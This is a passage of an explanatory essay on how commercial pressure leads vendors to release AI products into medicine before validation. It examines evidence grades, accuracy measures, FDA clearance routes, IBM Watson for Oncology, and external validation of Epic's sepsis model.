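# Commercial pressure and the release of general AI products into medicine before validation

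## What validation means in medicine, and how commercial pressure could be shown

General AI products are products or models that companies build for many uses, without designing and testing them for any one medical task. The best-known example is ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, which is used by doctors and patients as well as students, programmers and lawyers. Medicine expects validation, which means evidence that a product does a stated task well enough, for stated users, in a stated setting. General AI products often lack this evidence when they enter medicine. A company can offer the same model to twenty professions in a week, but testing whether it works in one of them can take years and may show that it doesn't.

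This mismatch is the basis for a claim about motive. The claim is that vendors, the companies that sell AI products, release a product into medicine before anyone has validated it there because they gain from showing that it works in many fields. It is easy to show that such early releases have happened, but hard to show that this incentive caused them.

Medicine is a good field in which to test the claim because so many people there check things for a living. Drug regulation has given doctors a shared idea of what proof looks like, hospitals keep records against which an outsider can compare a prediction, and academic physicians publish when a tool on their own wards disappoints them. A law firm or a school that buys the same model rarely has any of this. Seven deployments have left an unusually full record:

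- IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments
- a sepsis warning model from Epic, the health-records company
- medical transcription that relies on Whisper, OpenAI's speech-recognition model
- Pieces Technologies' software for hospitals, with its advertised error rate
- Ontario's purchase of AI scribes, software that listens to a medical visit and drafts the clinical note
- ChatGPT Health
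- AI Consult at Penda Health in Kenya, which researchers studied as clinics introduced it

Some of the seven cases involve general models used in medicine, and others involve medical products that one vendor sold to many hospitals. The sample is also biased, because auditors and journalists look where they already suspect a fault, so even well-documented cases cannot show how often early release goes wrong.

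### Validated for one use, unvalidated for another

Passing a medical licensing exam is decent evidence that a model can answer exam questions, which supply the patient's age, symptoms and test results in good order and usually a list of possible answers. A patient at home might type that her head has been killing her since lunch and leave out her stiff neck. The model may handle messages like hers well, but if nobody has tested it on them, it is unvalidated for that use, whatever its exam score.

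Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) measured this gap in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. Three doctors wrote ten everyday cases and agreed on the right course of action for each, on a five-step scale from self-care to an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that a good answer might name. The team then gave the cases to three large language models, the kind behind chatbots. Working alone from the full text, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time. Next, 1,298 members of the British public took the same cases, imagining themselves as the patient. Those who consulted the models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases. A control group did better using whatever they normally would at home, mostly search engines and trusted websites such as the NHS's.

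The transcripts show how information was lost between users and models. In 16 of the 30 conversations the team read closely, the user's opening message left out facts the model needed. The models still mentioned a relevant condition in roughly two thirds to three quarters of all conversations, but many users left it out of their final answer. Two people described symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, yet one was told to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

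Exam questions on the same conditions did not predict these results. In several cases a model scored above 80% on the questions while its users scored below 20%. Simulated patients, played by a second model, were only slightly better predictors. The team collected its data in autumn 2024 on GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+. Newer models have long since replaced all three, so the percentages should not be assumed to apply to products now on sale. The finding that success at one task did not predict success at a related one has held up better.

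### The ladder of evidence

Medical evidence about an AI product comes in grades, which run roughly from cheap to expensive.

| Kind of evidence | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Exam questions | Whether the model holds medical knowledge | Whether it can draw the facts out of a patient, and whether anyone acts well on the answer |
| Vignettes (short written patient cases) | How it reasons about a whole case, and how it compares with clinicians or other models | How it copes with missing or muddled information |
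| Old records | Accuracy on large numbers of real patients | Whether it works elsewhere, and whether staff would have acted on it |
| External validation (patients or sites that played no part in building it) | Whether accuracy survives a change of hospital or population | Accuracy at a particular buyer's site |
| Local validation (a buyer's test on its own patients, in its own workflow) | Whether it works here | Rare harms, and whether the result holds for the next buyer |
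| Prospective study (planned in advance, following the product in use) | What people do with it: the alerts they ignore, the drafts they sign unread | Whether care would have improved anyway, if there is no comparison group |
| Randomised trial with patient outcomes | Whether patients fare better because of it | Very rare harms, later versions, other settings |

A randomised study can still rank below the top. Bean and colleagues' experiment was randomised, but it used vignettes and its participants were not ill, so it belongs between the second row and the sixth. An ordinary vignette study has no users. Esmaeilzadeh (2025), in *Ethical implications of using general-purpose LLMs in clinical settings*, tested three models on five cases, using six styles of prompt. Clinicians rated the 90 answers and found critical safety issues in 12.2% of them. He describes the result as a measure of capability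 under optimal conditions, which is the right way to read any vignette study.

Results from old records are less reliable than they look, because a model can learn the habits of the hospital that supplied the records. For example, a doctor who orders a blood culture already suspects infection, so a model that uses the order can appear to predict the infection when it is partly relying on the doctor's suspicion. External validation reveals some of this problem, since habits differ between hospitals. A prospective study reveals more, because it shows whether the warning came early enough for anybody to use.

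In *AI for Health Care Quality and Patient Safety*, Xu, Veillard and Kong (2026) charted 275 publications and found that both prospective and external validation were uncommon. Only 13 publications recorded any measure of workflow or process. The screening favoured papers on prospective evaluation and set aside many whose main strength was external validation, so the finding about prospective validation is the more reliable of the two.

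The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, outlined a similar sequence for generative AI in August 2026. Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors* (2026) reported that the way hospitals and licensing bodies evaluate human clinicians inspired it. In the summary by a consultancy, Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper*, benchmark tests come first. Clinical confirmation follows, by methods of rising rigour:

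1. evaluation on old records
2. shadow deployment, in which the product runs on live cases without affecting care
3. conversations with standardised patients, people who act out a case
4. review by clinicians
5. prospective studies, which the agency would not ask of every device

The paper itself, FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, is for discussion only and binds nobody.

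### The measures

Most disputes about a medical AI product depend on a few numbers. In an invented example, a hospital runs a warning tool on 1,000 patients, 100 of whom have a dangerous infection.

| | Infected | Not infected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool flags the patient | 60 | 90 | 150 |
| Tool stays silent | 40 | 810 | 850 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the tool flags, here 60 of 100, or 60%. Positive predictive value is the share of its flags that are true cases, here 60 of 150, or 40%, so a nurse who answers five alarms will find two infections on average. A company could also advertise the tool as 87% accurate, since it classifies 870 of 1,000 patients correctly. That figure is nearly worthless here because a tool that never flagged anyone would classify 900 correctly, for an accuracy of 90%.

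If the same tool is used on a ward where only 20 patients in 1,000 have the infection, and it still catches 60% of them and wrongly flags 10% of everyone else, it raises 12 true alarms and 98 false ones. Its positive predictive value drops to 11% even though the software hasn't changed, which is a clear reason for local validation.

AUC (area under the curve) measures how well a tool's scores rank patients. A tool of this kind gives each patient a score, and someone then picks the cut-off above which it raises an alarm. Pairing every infected patient with every uninfected one makes 90,000 pairs. The AUC is the share of pairs in which the infected patient has the higher score, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.0; at 0.8, the tool ranks 72,000 pairs correctly. Because AUC does not depend on the cut-off, a vendor can quote a respectable figure for a tool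 that misses 40 infections in 100 at the hospital's chosen cut-off.

For products that advise people where to seek care, the measure is under-triage, which means advising less urgent care than the case requires. If all 100 infected patients needed a hospital that day and a chatbot told 40 of them to wait, it under-triaged 40%. The opposite error wastes a hospital bed or the patient's time rather than delaying care, so the two errors need to be counted separately.

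### Intended use and the 510(k) route

Whether device law applies to a product depends largely on its intended use, which the FDA's guidance *The 510(k) Program* (2014) defines as "the general purpose of the device or its function". The agency determines intended use from the labelling that the maker proposes. Two companies could therefore sell identical code, one for drafting text and the other for spotting infections, and face quite different obligations.

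Most AI devices reach the US market through the 510(k) procedure, named after a section of the governing statute. The maker names a predicate, a similar device already legally on sale. The FDA asks whether the two have the same intended use, and then whether they share the same technology. If the technology differs, the new device must raise no different questions of safety and effectiveness, and the maker must show that it is as safe and effective as the predicate. Premarket approval, the stricter route for high-risk devices, requires the maker to demonstrate safety and effectiveness without relying on a comparison with another device. In 2014 the FDA's main device office asked for clinical data in fewer than 10% of 510(k) submissions. Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) note in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* that clearance does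 not require prospective human testing.

The same guidance recognises that evidence for one use may not be enough for another. A move from adults to children, from hospital to home or from diagnosis to screening can create a new intended use, for which evidence from the old device is no longer adequate. But the FDA rarely refuses a device for this reason, which accounts for about one in ten refusals.

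The route yields little evidence. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, reviewed every AI device that the FDA had authorised by December 2025. They could link 34 to a registered trial, and three of those trials had a main endpoint that matters directly to patients, such as death or serious illness. The count misses companies' unpublished tests, and without a comparison group of ordinary devices it cannot show that AI devices have weaker evidence than others. It is still consistent with *FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence Medical Devices in Orthopaedic Surgery*, which found that 68.6% of devices reported an analysis of old records, 8.6% a formal clinical trial and 22.8% no clinical testing.

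General AI products mostly fall outside even this system. The trade publication MedTech Dive reported after the FDA's August paper that no medical device on the US market uses generative AI in a regulated way. The law firm Covington notes in *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) that the FDA paper leaves open which generative functions count as devices. The 2014 guidance uses a scalpel to show how general and specific claims differ. A maker may describe a scalpel as a tool for cutting tissue, but if it sells the scalpel for removing a particular kind of cancerous cell, it has made a specific medical claim. Saying that a chatbot "answers questions" is like the general description of the scalpel, and the chatbot's maker has a reason to keep the description general.

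### Evidence of commercial pressure, and the rival explanations

Every company wants to sell, including those that wait for evidence, so a commercial motive alone doesn't explain a particular release. Abulibdeh and colleagues describe how the motive might work: reaching the market quickly brings money and reputation, investors value young companies more on regulatory clearance than on clinical benefit, and insurers pay for cleared devices regardless of the evidence on outcomes. Their account is plausible, but they did not measure how strong any of these incentives is.

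The best evidence of commercial pressure would be internal documents, such as a test result, complaint or email, showing that a company knew its product had a fault in the use it was sold for, and sold it anyway. That would rule out an innocent mistake. But such documents usually become public through leaks, lawsuits or official inquiries, so their absence from the public record proves little.

Contracts and tenders are easier to obtain. They may show that a vendor paid customers to adopt its product, or that a buyer gave accuracy almost no weight when scoring bids. Such terms establish that an incentive existed and who created it, but not whether it changed anyone's decision. Statistical association is the weakest evidence on its own. For example, Lee and colleagues found more recalls among publicly traded makers' devices and wrote only that this "may reflect" investor pressure.

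A company may also release a product before validation for reasons other than commercial pressure. It may have made an honest error, testing in good faith on old records and overestimating what the result showed. Buyers may have wanted the product before the evidence existed because they were short of staff or overloaded with paperwork. Users may have needed it too. Surveys that Bean and colleagues cite found that one in six American adults consulted chatbots about health at least monthly, and a company can argue that a version designed with some attention to medicine is better than what people already use. Trials are also hard to run, because they must fit into working clinics with incompatible record systems, and the company may have replaced the software by the time a trial ends.

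These explanations overlap. A hospital's demand is also a source of revenue for the vendor, and a trial is too slow only compared with what an earlier sale would bring. The order of events can sometimes distinguish the explanations, such as whether the company learned of the fault before or after the sale, and whether the customer or the salesperson made the first contact.

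## IBM Watson in cancer care

In February 2011 an IBM computer system called Watson beat two champions of the American television quiz *Jeopardy!*. For each clue it searched a large store of text, drew up possible answers and gave the one with the highest score. This method suits quiz clues because each has one right answer, which somebody has usually written down. Choosing a cancer treatment is different because two good oncologists may disagree about the same patient, and there may be no trial that settles the matter.

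IBM turned Watson into a brand for a family of products, which it sold to banks, manufacturers and hospitals. It badly needed the sales, as its revenue had fallen for 21 quarters in a row by September 2017, according to *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care*, an investigation by the medical news site STAT, republished in Scientific American. IBM put the health-care market at $200 billion over the next several years and employed 7,000 people in its Watson health division. It had also bought several companies for their medical data, including Truven for $2.6 billion. MIT Technology Review's *A Reality Check for IBM's AI Ambitions* (2017) said IBM was "essentially betting its future on" Watson.

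IBM took part in two separate cancer projects. In Houston, the MD Anderson Cancer Center paid IBM to help build the Oncology Expert Advisor, which never came into use. In New York, doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center trained Watson for Oncology, which IBM sold around the world.

### The Oncology Expert Advisor at MD Anderson

Lynda Chin, who chaired MD Anderson's department of genomic medicine, told auditors that she made the first approach to IBM, according to The Medical Republic's *When it comes to medical care, the dreams of artificial intelligence*. The first contract, signed in June 2012 for $2.4 million, covered a pilot for patients with lower-risk myelodysplastic syndrome, a bone marrow disease that can turn into leukaemia. The software would read patients' records alongside the medical literature, suggest treatments and find clinical trials they could join. Chin's larger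 aim was to raise the standard of cancer care worldwide.

MD Anderson added five types of leukaemia to the project after eight months, and lung cancer two years later, according to the trade magazine CIO. The hospital extended the IBM contract 12 times. By September 2016 it had spent $62.1 million, about $39 million on IBM and most of the rest on the consultancy PwC, which was supposed to write a business plan for the product.

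PwC's contract also called for pilots at other hospitals, but none took place, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *4 reasons MD Anderson put IBM Watson on hold*. Chin told the auditors that partner hospitals showed little interest and that compliance and security reviews of the shared database took too long. The commentator Dinsmore, in *More Trainwreck Thoughts*, finds these reasons hard to reconcile, because a hospital that doesn't want a product never gets as far as reviewing its security. The two reasons could apply to different hospitals, though. Meanwhile MD Anderson changed its electronic records system, and nobody adapted the Advisor to read the new one. IBM ended its support in September 2016.

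The University of Texas System, which runs MD Anderson, published an internal audit of the project in January 2017. Most of the auditors' complaints were about purchasing. Only one of seven service agreements was competitively bid. The other six were worth $51.4 million, and MD Anderson had not formally justified two of them. Ars Technica reported that some fees were just below the level that required approval from the university's board. The auditors also checked ten invoices and found evidence of proper review for two. They found email discussions for three more, staff recalled verbal approval of payment for four, and the auditors found nothing conclusive for the last.

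They also reported that MD Anderson had paid some invoices in full whether or not the contractor had delivered what it promised. Chin rejected this in Xconomy's *UT's Lynda Chin Responds to Flap Over MD Anderson and Watson Project*. She said the contractors had delivered, though not exactly what a contract written 18 months earlier described. The university's chancellor, William McRaven, accepted that research goals change, but wrote that the records were too incomplete to tell whether anyone had met the revised goals. Poor records also hinder medical validation, which needs a stated task. A project that moves from one marrow disease to several leukaemias to lung cancer without properly recording its targets leaves little to test the software against.

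The auditors examined only contracts and compliance, not the science, and said that an outside consultant was reviewing the system itself. They recorded the oncology staff's statement that the lung cancer version had come close to 90% accuracy in internal tests and needed significant updating before further testing. IBM's official reply, quoted in *IBM Watson Lost MD Anderson, but Has Plenty of Momentum*, presented the staff's 90% figure as the state's own finding and left out the need for updating. Becker's Hospital Review describes the figure as agreement with experts, which is a weaker claim than accuracy. IBM also called the pilot a success that MD Anderson could have taken further.

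The contract gave IBM a financial stake in a full rollout. If the system went into operation, IBM would receive about a third of the value the hospital derived from it, and at least $450,000 a month, according to the clause Dinsmore quotes. According to The Medical Republic, another clause said the work should help IBM see how such data could feed into an oncology product it was developing with the insurer WellPoint. IBM publicly suggested that the software was much closer to use than it was. In 2013 it gave *Forbes* the impression that doctors would be using Watson with patients within months, MIT Technology Review reported.

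MD Anderson lost a great deal of money on the Advisor, but it never released the unvalidated product into ordinary care. Its last agreement with IBM stated that the Advisor was not ready for clinical use and prohibited its use in treating patients, except as needed for testing. IBM's other cancer project is the one relevant to early release.

### How Memorial Sloan Kettering trained Watson for Oncology

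Memorial Sloan Kettering agreed in 2012 to train Watson, and IBM began selling the result about two years later, when it covered only a handful of cancers. Hospitals paid between $200 and $1,000 per patient, depending on how many Watson products they bought. At Jupiter Medical Center in Florida, a nurse typed in the patients' details and clicked a button marked "Ask Watson". Watson then listed treatments, with recommendations in green, alternatives in orange and treatments to avoid in red, along with relevant articles.

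Watson's colour for each treatment came from doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering, who had decided which treatment went with which kind of patient. The software looked up supporting literature separately. Some buyers believed that the colours summed up the world's medical knowledge, and one of Jupiter's doctors said he told patients it was "a worldwide consultation".

Taewoo Kang, a breast cancer surgeon in South Korea, noticed that Watson's recommendations did not always match the studies attached to them. Watson sometimes recommended a taxane, a type of chemotherapy drug, for patients whose cancer had not spread to the lymph nodes. Kang normally reserved taxanes for patients whose cancer had spread there. The study Watson attached was also about those patients, and nothing on the screen explained the mismatch.

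Scientific American describes a training session on bladder cancer that STAT's reporters attended. Five IBM engineers took three oncologists through a series of scenarios. One question was what Watson should recommend when the cancer has persisted through six rounds of chemotherapy. The surgeon said that removing the bladder seldom cured such patients. The radiation specialist, Marisa Kollmeier, pointed out that without evidence nobody could know whether an option belonged in green, but the oncologists still had to pick a colour.

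STAT's *IBM's Watson supercomputer recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' cancer treatments, internal documents show* (2018) reported from internal IBM slides that many of the cases used to train Watson were "synthetic", meaning that doctors at the hospital had made them up. Each synthetic case paired an imaginary patient with the treatment the doctor preferred, and the software learned to recommend the same treatment for similar patients. One or two doctors did the training for each type of cancer. By July 2017 they had supplied 635 cases for lung cancer and 106 for ovarian cancer, and nobody had consulted a statistician about how many were enough.

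Memorial Sloan Kettering had sensible reasons for training Watson on invented patient cases. The developers started with historical records, but those reflected treatment under old guidelines, and guidelines can change fast. Mark Kris, the hospital's lead trainer, said that a single conference presentation had changed the treatment of metastatic lung cancer worldwide within a week. Invented cases also let the trainers include a wider range of treatments than the hospital's own patients had received.

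The imaginary patients used to train Watson had no outcomes, so their cases contained no information on whether a treatment worked. Real patients' records alone would not have fixed this. STAT's reporters learned that later training sessions on bladder cancer would use some real records, but the trainers would still teach Watson which treatments the hospital had preferred, regardless of how the patients fared.

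Andrew Seidman, another lead trainer, called the result "a very unapologetic bias". He argued that experience with a vast number of patients is the next best thing to randomised trials, and that doctors who rarely see an unusual cancer should be able to draw on it. That is a good reason to ask Memorial Sloan Kettering for a second opinion, but a weaker reason to trust software that one or two of its specialists trained on a few hundred invented cases, especially if the patient lives in a country with different drugs, guidelines and insurance.

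### Agreement with doctors as a measure

Most of the public research on Watson for Oncology measured concordance, the share of cases in which its advice matches the doctors' decision. Researchers typically enter the details of patients already discussed by a tumour board (a panel of cancer specialists) into Watson and count the matches. Zhou, Zeng and Li (2021), in *A meta-analysis of Watson for Oncology in clinical application*, pooled nine studies with 2,463 patients. They used a generous definition of a match, which included any case where the board's choice was among Watson's "recommended" or "for consideration" treatments, even if Watson ranked another treatment above it.

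The review *Leveraging artificial intelligence to support surgical oncology multidisciplinary team decision-making* covered 26 studies of Watson, in which agreement ranged from 23.2% to 95.83%. The Indian and Thai figures below come from the summary in *Differential impact of cognitive computing augmented by real world evidence*, and the Shanghai figures from *Artificial Intelligence in Decision-Making for Colorectal Cancer Treatment Strategy*. The Danish hospital did not publish its test, but its doctors described it to STAT.

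| Country | Patients | Agreement with local doctors |
|---|---|---|
| India | Four cancers | Lung 96.4%, breast 93%, rectal 92.7%, colon 81.0% |
| Thailand | 590 cases, nine cancers | 81% on past cases, 80% on new ones |
| China (Shanghai) | 250 with colorectal cancer | 91% overall, 72% for stage II rectal cancer |
| Denmark | Not stated | About 33% |

Some of the disagreement had little to do with medicine. In one Chinese study, cost was the main reason for it. South Korean researchers found that the national insurance system did not cover the treatment Watson recommended most often for breast cancer. Leif Jensen, whose centre at the Rigshospitalet in Copenhagen includes the oncology department, raised a scientific objection. He told IBM that Watson put too much weight on American studies and too little on large European ones.

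Even 96% agreement would not show that patients benefit. Watson reproduces the preferences of specialists in New York, so high agreement in India mostly shows that specialists in both places think alike. If both groups overrate a drug, Watson will match the board's choice, but patients will be no better off. If Watson recommended a better treatment than the board chose, the researchers would have to count it as a miss. To measure benefit, they would need to compare the outcomes of patients treated with and without Watson's advice. When STAT investigated in 2017, IBM executives said they were pursuing studies of Watson's effect on doctors and patients but had completed none.

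The best argument for concordance is that a tool that reliably copies a good tumour board could stand in for one. S.P. Somashekhar of Manipal Hospitals in India said that for every case his board discussed, there were five it had no time for. In Mongolia, a hospital with no cancer specialists followed Watson's suggestions nearly 100% of the time. Patients there would otherwise have seen a generalist with little or no cancer training, so a copy of Memorial Sloan Kettering's opinion may well have been an improvement. But the staff were also poorly equipped to recognise a dangerous recommendation.

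Who measured the agreement between Watson and doctors also matters. By September 2017, all but one of the studies had come from a paying customer, had IBM staff among their authors, or both. *Comparison of an oncology clinical decision-support system's recommendations with actual treatment decisions* (Suwanvecho, Suwanrusme and colleagues, 2021) fit the same pattern, with authors from IBM and from a Thai hospital that used Watson. The Danish doctors were still deciding whether to buy Watson when they found 33% agreement, and they turned it down.

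### The internal slides

Andrew Norden, an oncologist and the deputy chief health officer of IBM Watson Health, gave two presentations about the product in June and July 2017. The slides circulated widely among the division's managers, and a year later STAT reported on the slides it had seen. Customers and IBM's medical specialists had identified "multiple examples of unsafe and incorrect treatment recommendations". A doctor at Jupiter told IBM that the hospital couldn't use Watson for most cases. He said the hospital had bought it "for marketing" and in the hope that IBM would eventually deliver what it had promised.

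In one example, Watson recommended combination chemotherapy and bevacizumab for a 65-year-old man with newly diagnosed lung cancer and signs of severe bleeding. Bevacizumab starves tumours by blocking the growth of blood vessels. Its American label carried a boxed warning, the most serious kind, that the drug can cause severe or fatal haemorrhage and that doctors should not give it to patients who are bleeding seriously.

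Memorial Sloan Kettering replied that it believed this came from IBM's testing of the system and that no real patient had received the advice. STAT also noted that the slides mentioned no harm to patients. The man may never have existed, and the test arguably worked, since it exposed the fault. But hospitals were already paying for the product. A single example also doesn't show how often Watson gave advice this bad, and the published portions of the slides include no error rate.

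Norden wrote that the concordance studies had been "designed in a way that makes negative findings ...". He expected sophisticated buyers to want prospective studies showing that Watson improved quality, saved money or brought care closer to guidelines, and he thought the system as it stood was unlikely to do any of these. He nevertheless advised against a rigorous study at that point because it would be "a very high-risk endeavor" and might have "serious adverse business consequences".

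A senior manager believed that the product needed a proper test but gave the effect on the business as a reason not to run one, which is unusually direct evidence of commercial pressure. In public, when STAT asked him whether IBM should have run a clinical trial before selling Watson, he said instead that nobody had ever run a randomised trial of parachutes either, because their value was obvious.

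IBM kept promoting the product. In the month of the first presentation, Deborah DiSanzo, who ran Watson Health, told STAT that doctors would revolt if she took Watson away. In 2018, well after the slides had circulated, IBM senior vice president John Kelly said that Watson had taken in all of Memorial Sloan Kettering's data on past patients and their results. Sales appear to have grown. More than 50 hospitals had agreements to use Watson for Oncology in September 2017, and by July 2018 IBM said 230 were using it, though the two counts may have used different definitions.

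IBM answered that it had continually improved the software in response to customers and new science. It had issued 11 releases in the past year, which added national guidelines for several cancers. Adding these guidelines may have fixed some of the faults, since Norden had suggested basing recommendations on standard guidelines, but IBM's statement included no test results showing that the advice had become safer. Memorial Sloan Kettering said the criticism reflected a robust development process, and that the treating doctor always made the final decision.

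The slides date from about three years after the first sales, so they can't show what IBM knew when it launched the product. They also give the view of one manager, Norden, who may have had an interest in the solution he proposed. One presentation suggested that patient data from a company called Cota could help fix Watson, and Norden left to join Cota that August. His move justifies some caution about the solution, but it does little to discredit the complaints, which came from customers and other IBM employees.

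### The sale, and what each check could see

In 2022 IBM sold much of Watson Health, mainly its data and imaging products, to the private equity firm Francisco Partners, which renamed the business Merative. By then the cancer projects had undergone several kinds of scrutiny, but none covered everything a hospital needed to know.

The Texas auditors could demand contracts and invoices, and they found the buying process in disarray. But their audit did not cover Watson for Oncology, and it provided very little evidence about whether the Advisor gave good advice. The concordance studies found local obstacles such as cost and insurance cover. They were poorly suited to detecting dangerous recommendations, because a recommendation that could kill a patient lowers the score by exactly as much as choosing a different but equally good drug.

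Yoon Sup Choi, a South Korean investor and researcher, told STAT that neither his country nor the United States required IBM to run a clinical trial before selling Watson to hospitals. That left much of the checking to the buyers. The Danish hospital tested Watson cheaply before buying anything and found that it disagreed with the local doctors about most patients, though the test could not establish which of them was right.

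IBM's own specialists and customers, who were best placed to judge the product, found the unsafe recommendations. Their findings reached the managers who could have paused sales. Other hospitals learned of the problem only about a year later, when journalists obtained the slides.

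## Epic's sepsis warning model

Sepsis is an uncontrolled reaction to an infection, in which inflammation damages the patient's own organs. About one in three people who die in American hospitals has it. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) cites research linking each hour's delay in treatment to a 4% rise in mortality. But the early signs are vague. Tom Valley, an intensive-care doctor quoted in the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024), said it can be very hard to tell which patients with an infection can go home with antibiotics and which may need intensive care.

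Epic Systems makes electronic health record software, which 56% of American hospitals and health systems used in 2021. The software includes the Epic Sepsis Model, which estimates each patient's risk of sepsis from their record. The first version was a logistic regression, a fairly old and simple statistical method. It multiplies facts such as age, pulse, blood results and medicines by fixed weights, adds them up and converts the total to a score from 0 to 100. Epic set the weights using about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015. The software recalculates the score every 15 or 20 minutes and raises an alert when it reaches a cut-off that the hospital chooses. Epic recommended a cut-off between 5 and 8.

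Epic's sepsis model was built for one medical task, unlike a general AI product such as ChatGPT. It belongs among these cases because hospitals used it without evidence that it worked on their own patients. The model was fitted to patients at three health systems and then used at hundreds of other hospitals, though few people outside Epic had checked whether it was still accurate.

Epic's sepsis model spread easily because it came with a records system the hospitals already had. A hospital that wanted Watson for Oncology had to sign a contract and pay for each patient. Epic told Becker's Hospital Review that it doesn't charge for the sepsis model (*Epic pays hospitals that use its EHR algorithms, report finds*), and the model already had access to the data it needed. Somebody usually has to justify the price of new software, but a hospital can turn on a free feature with much less argument.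 By 2021, 170 Epic customers, representing hundreds of hospitals, used the model, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*. No regulator had cleared it. Ethics Unwrapped's *A.I. Transparency* notes that the FDA first cleared an AI tool for detecting sepsis in 2024, and that the tool came from another company.

### The Michigan validation

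The University of Michigan's hospital was using Epic's sepsis model when Karandeep Singh, a kidney specialist and data scientist there, became chair of a committee that oversaw machine learning. He grew curious about how little the vendors of such tools disclosed. Epic had told customers that the model was highly accurate, but no one had independently validated it, according to a *Wired* report quoted in Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*.

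*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles, Singh and colleagues, June 2021) reviewed 38,455 hospitalisations of 27,697 patients between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the hospitalisations. The model's score reached 6, the hospital's own cut-off, in 6,971 hospitalisations, of which 843 involved sepsis and 6,128 did not. The score stayed below 6 in the other 1,709 hospitalisations with sepsis.

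| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model's sensitivity was 33% (843 of 2,552), and its positive predictive value was 12% (843 of 6,971). Its AUC was 0.63, below the 0.76 to 0.83 reported in Epic's documents.

At these rates, about 18 of every 100 patients will set off an alert, and two of those 18 have sepsis or will develop it. Another four or five patients will develop it without any alert. A nurse who responds only to the first alert for each patient has to check eight patients to find one case. If she responded every time the score rose above the alert threshold, looking for sepsis within the next four hours, she would make 109 checks per case. People who get this many false alarms tend to stop responding to them, which hospitals call alert fatigue.

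Many of the correct alerts were also of little use, because the doctors had already acted. Of the 843 septic patients the model flagged, only 183 had not received timely antibiotics, meaning before sepsis began or within three hours after. On average, staff would have had to answer 38 alerts to reach one septic patient whose treatment was late. The doctors also gave timely antibiotics to 60% of the septic patients the model missed. In total, roughly 870 septic patients did not receive timely antibiotics, and the model flagged about one in five of them.

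In April 2020, a few weeks into the COVID-19 pandemic, the University of Michigan's hospital paused the alerts after nurses complained that there were too many. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, later found that alerts had also increased at other hospitals. The share of patients setting off an alert each day went from 9% to 21% as the virus arrived, and the total number of alerts rose by 43% even though the hospitals had 35% fewer patients. The higher share is explained by cancelled operations, which had left the wards with a sicker mix of patients. Staff had to deal with the extra alerts, but the researchers did not test whether those alerts were accurate.

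### Epic's reply

Epic objected that the researchers had chosen a low cut-off. In a statement quoted in Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, the company said that a cut-off of 6 would suit a rapid response team that "wants to cast a wide net", and that a higher value would be better for ordinary doctors and nurses. Epic also called the set-up hypothetical, but Michigan did use a cut-off of 6, which was within Epic's recommended range.

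A higher cut-off would have meant fewer false alarms, but it would also have missed more than 1,709 cases, since raising it can only remove alerts. It would not have changed the AUC, which does not depend on the cut-off. Epic's objection is fair about alert fatigue, but it doesn't explain the gap between the AUC of 0.63 and the company's own figures.

Epic also cited the 183 patients, saying the model would probably have caught them when doctors might have missed them. The researchers had used the same number to show how little the model added. Whether 183 is a lot depends on how much staff time the other 6,788 alerts took and how many unnecessary antibiotics they led to, and neither side measured that.

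Epic told Tech Brew (2021) that the study lacked "the required validation, analysis, and tuning that organizations need to do before deployment". If hospitals must do all this before using the model, Epic's published accuracy was never a sufficient reason to use it. Some hospitals told STAT that patients had benefited once they had refined the model, though this took them at least a year. Yet hospitals commonly install such tools without testing them first.

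Epic denied that the model was secret, saying that administrators could see the full formula and customers could read accuracy figures on its customer website. This access helps hospitals with their own data scientists, but not small hospitals without any or academics whose employers aren't customers.

### What counts as sepsis, and when it begins

No single test shows that a patient has sepsis, so anyone who builds or checks a model must first decide which patients count as cases. Epic used billing codes. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Singh said that billing practices differ between hospitals and departments, and that codes are a poor guide to who had sepsis. Wong, Otles and colleagues counted patients who met the surveillance criteria of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). They also counted patients with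 a relevant diagnosis code, but only if the record showed two signs of inflammation and one of organ dysfunction within six hours of each other.

The two sides also defined the onset of sepsis differently. Epic set it at the time a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests. Singh said this amounted to predicting "sepsis that was recognized by clinicians at the time it was recognized by clinicians". He objected that Epic had measured something of little clinical use, since a doctor who has just ordered antibiotics doesn't need a warning. He did not accuse the company of miscalculating.

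The definition of a sepsis case seems to explain only part of the gap between Michigan's result and Epic's figures. Dutta and colleagues later evaluated the revised version of the model on 198,494 encounters at Mass General Brigham, a group of hospitals in New England, under three standard definitions. With the same patients and the same scores, the number of sepsis cases ranged from 2,366 to 5,832 and the AUC from 0.85 to 0.94, depending on the definition. That difference of 0.09 is smaller than the gap between Michigan's AUC and Epic's figures, which was between 0.13 and 0.20. The comparison is rough because the model version and the hospitals differ.

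### Alerts that come after treatment

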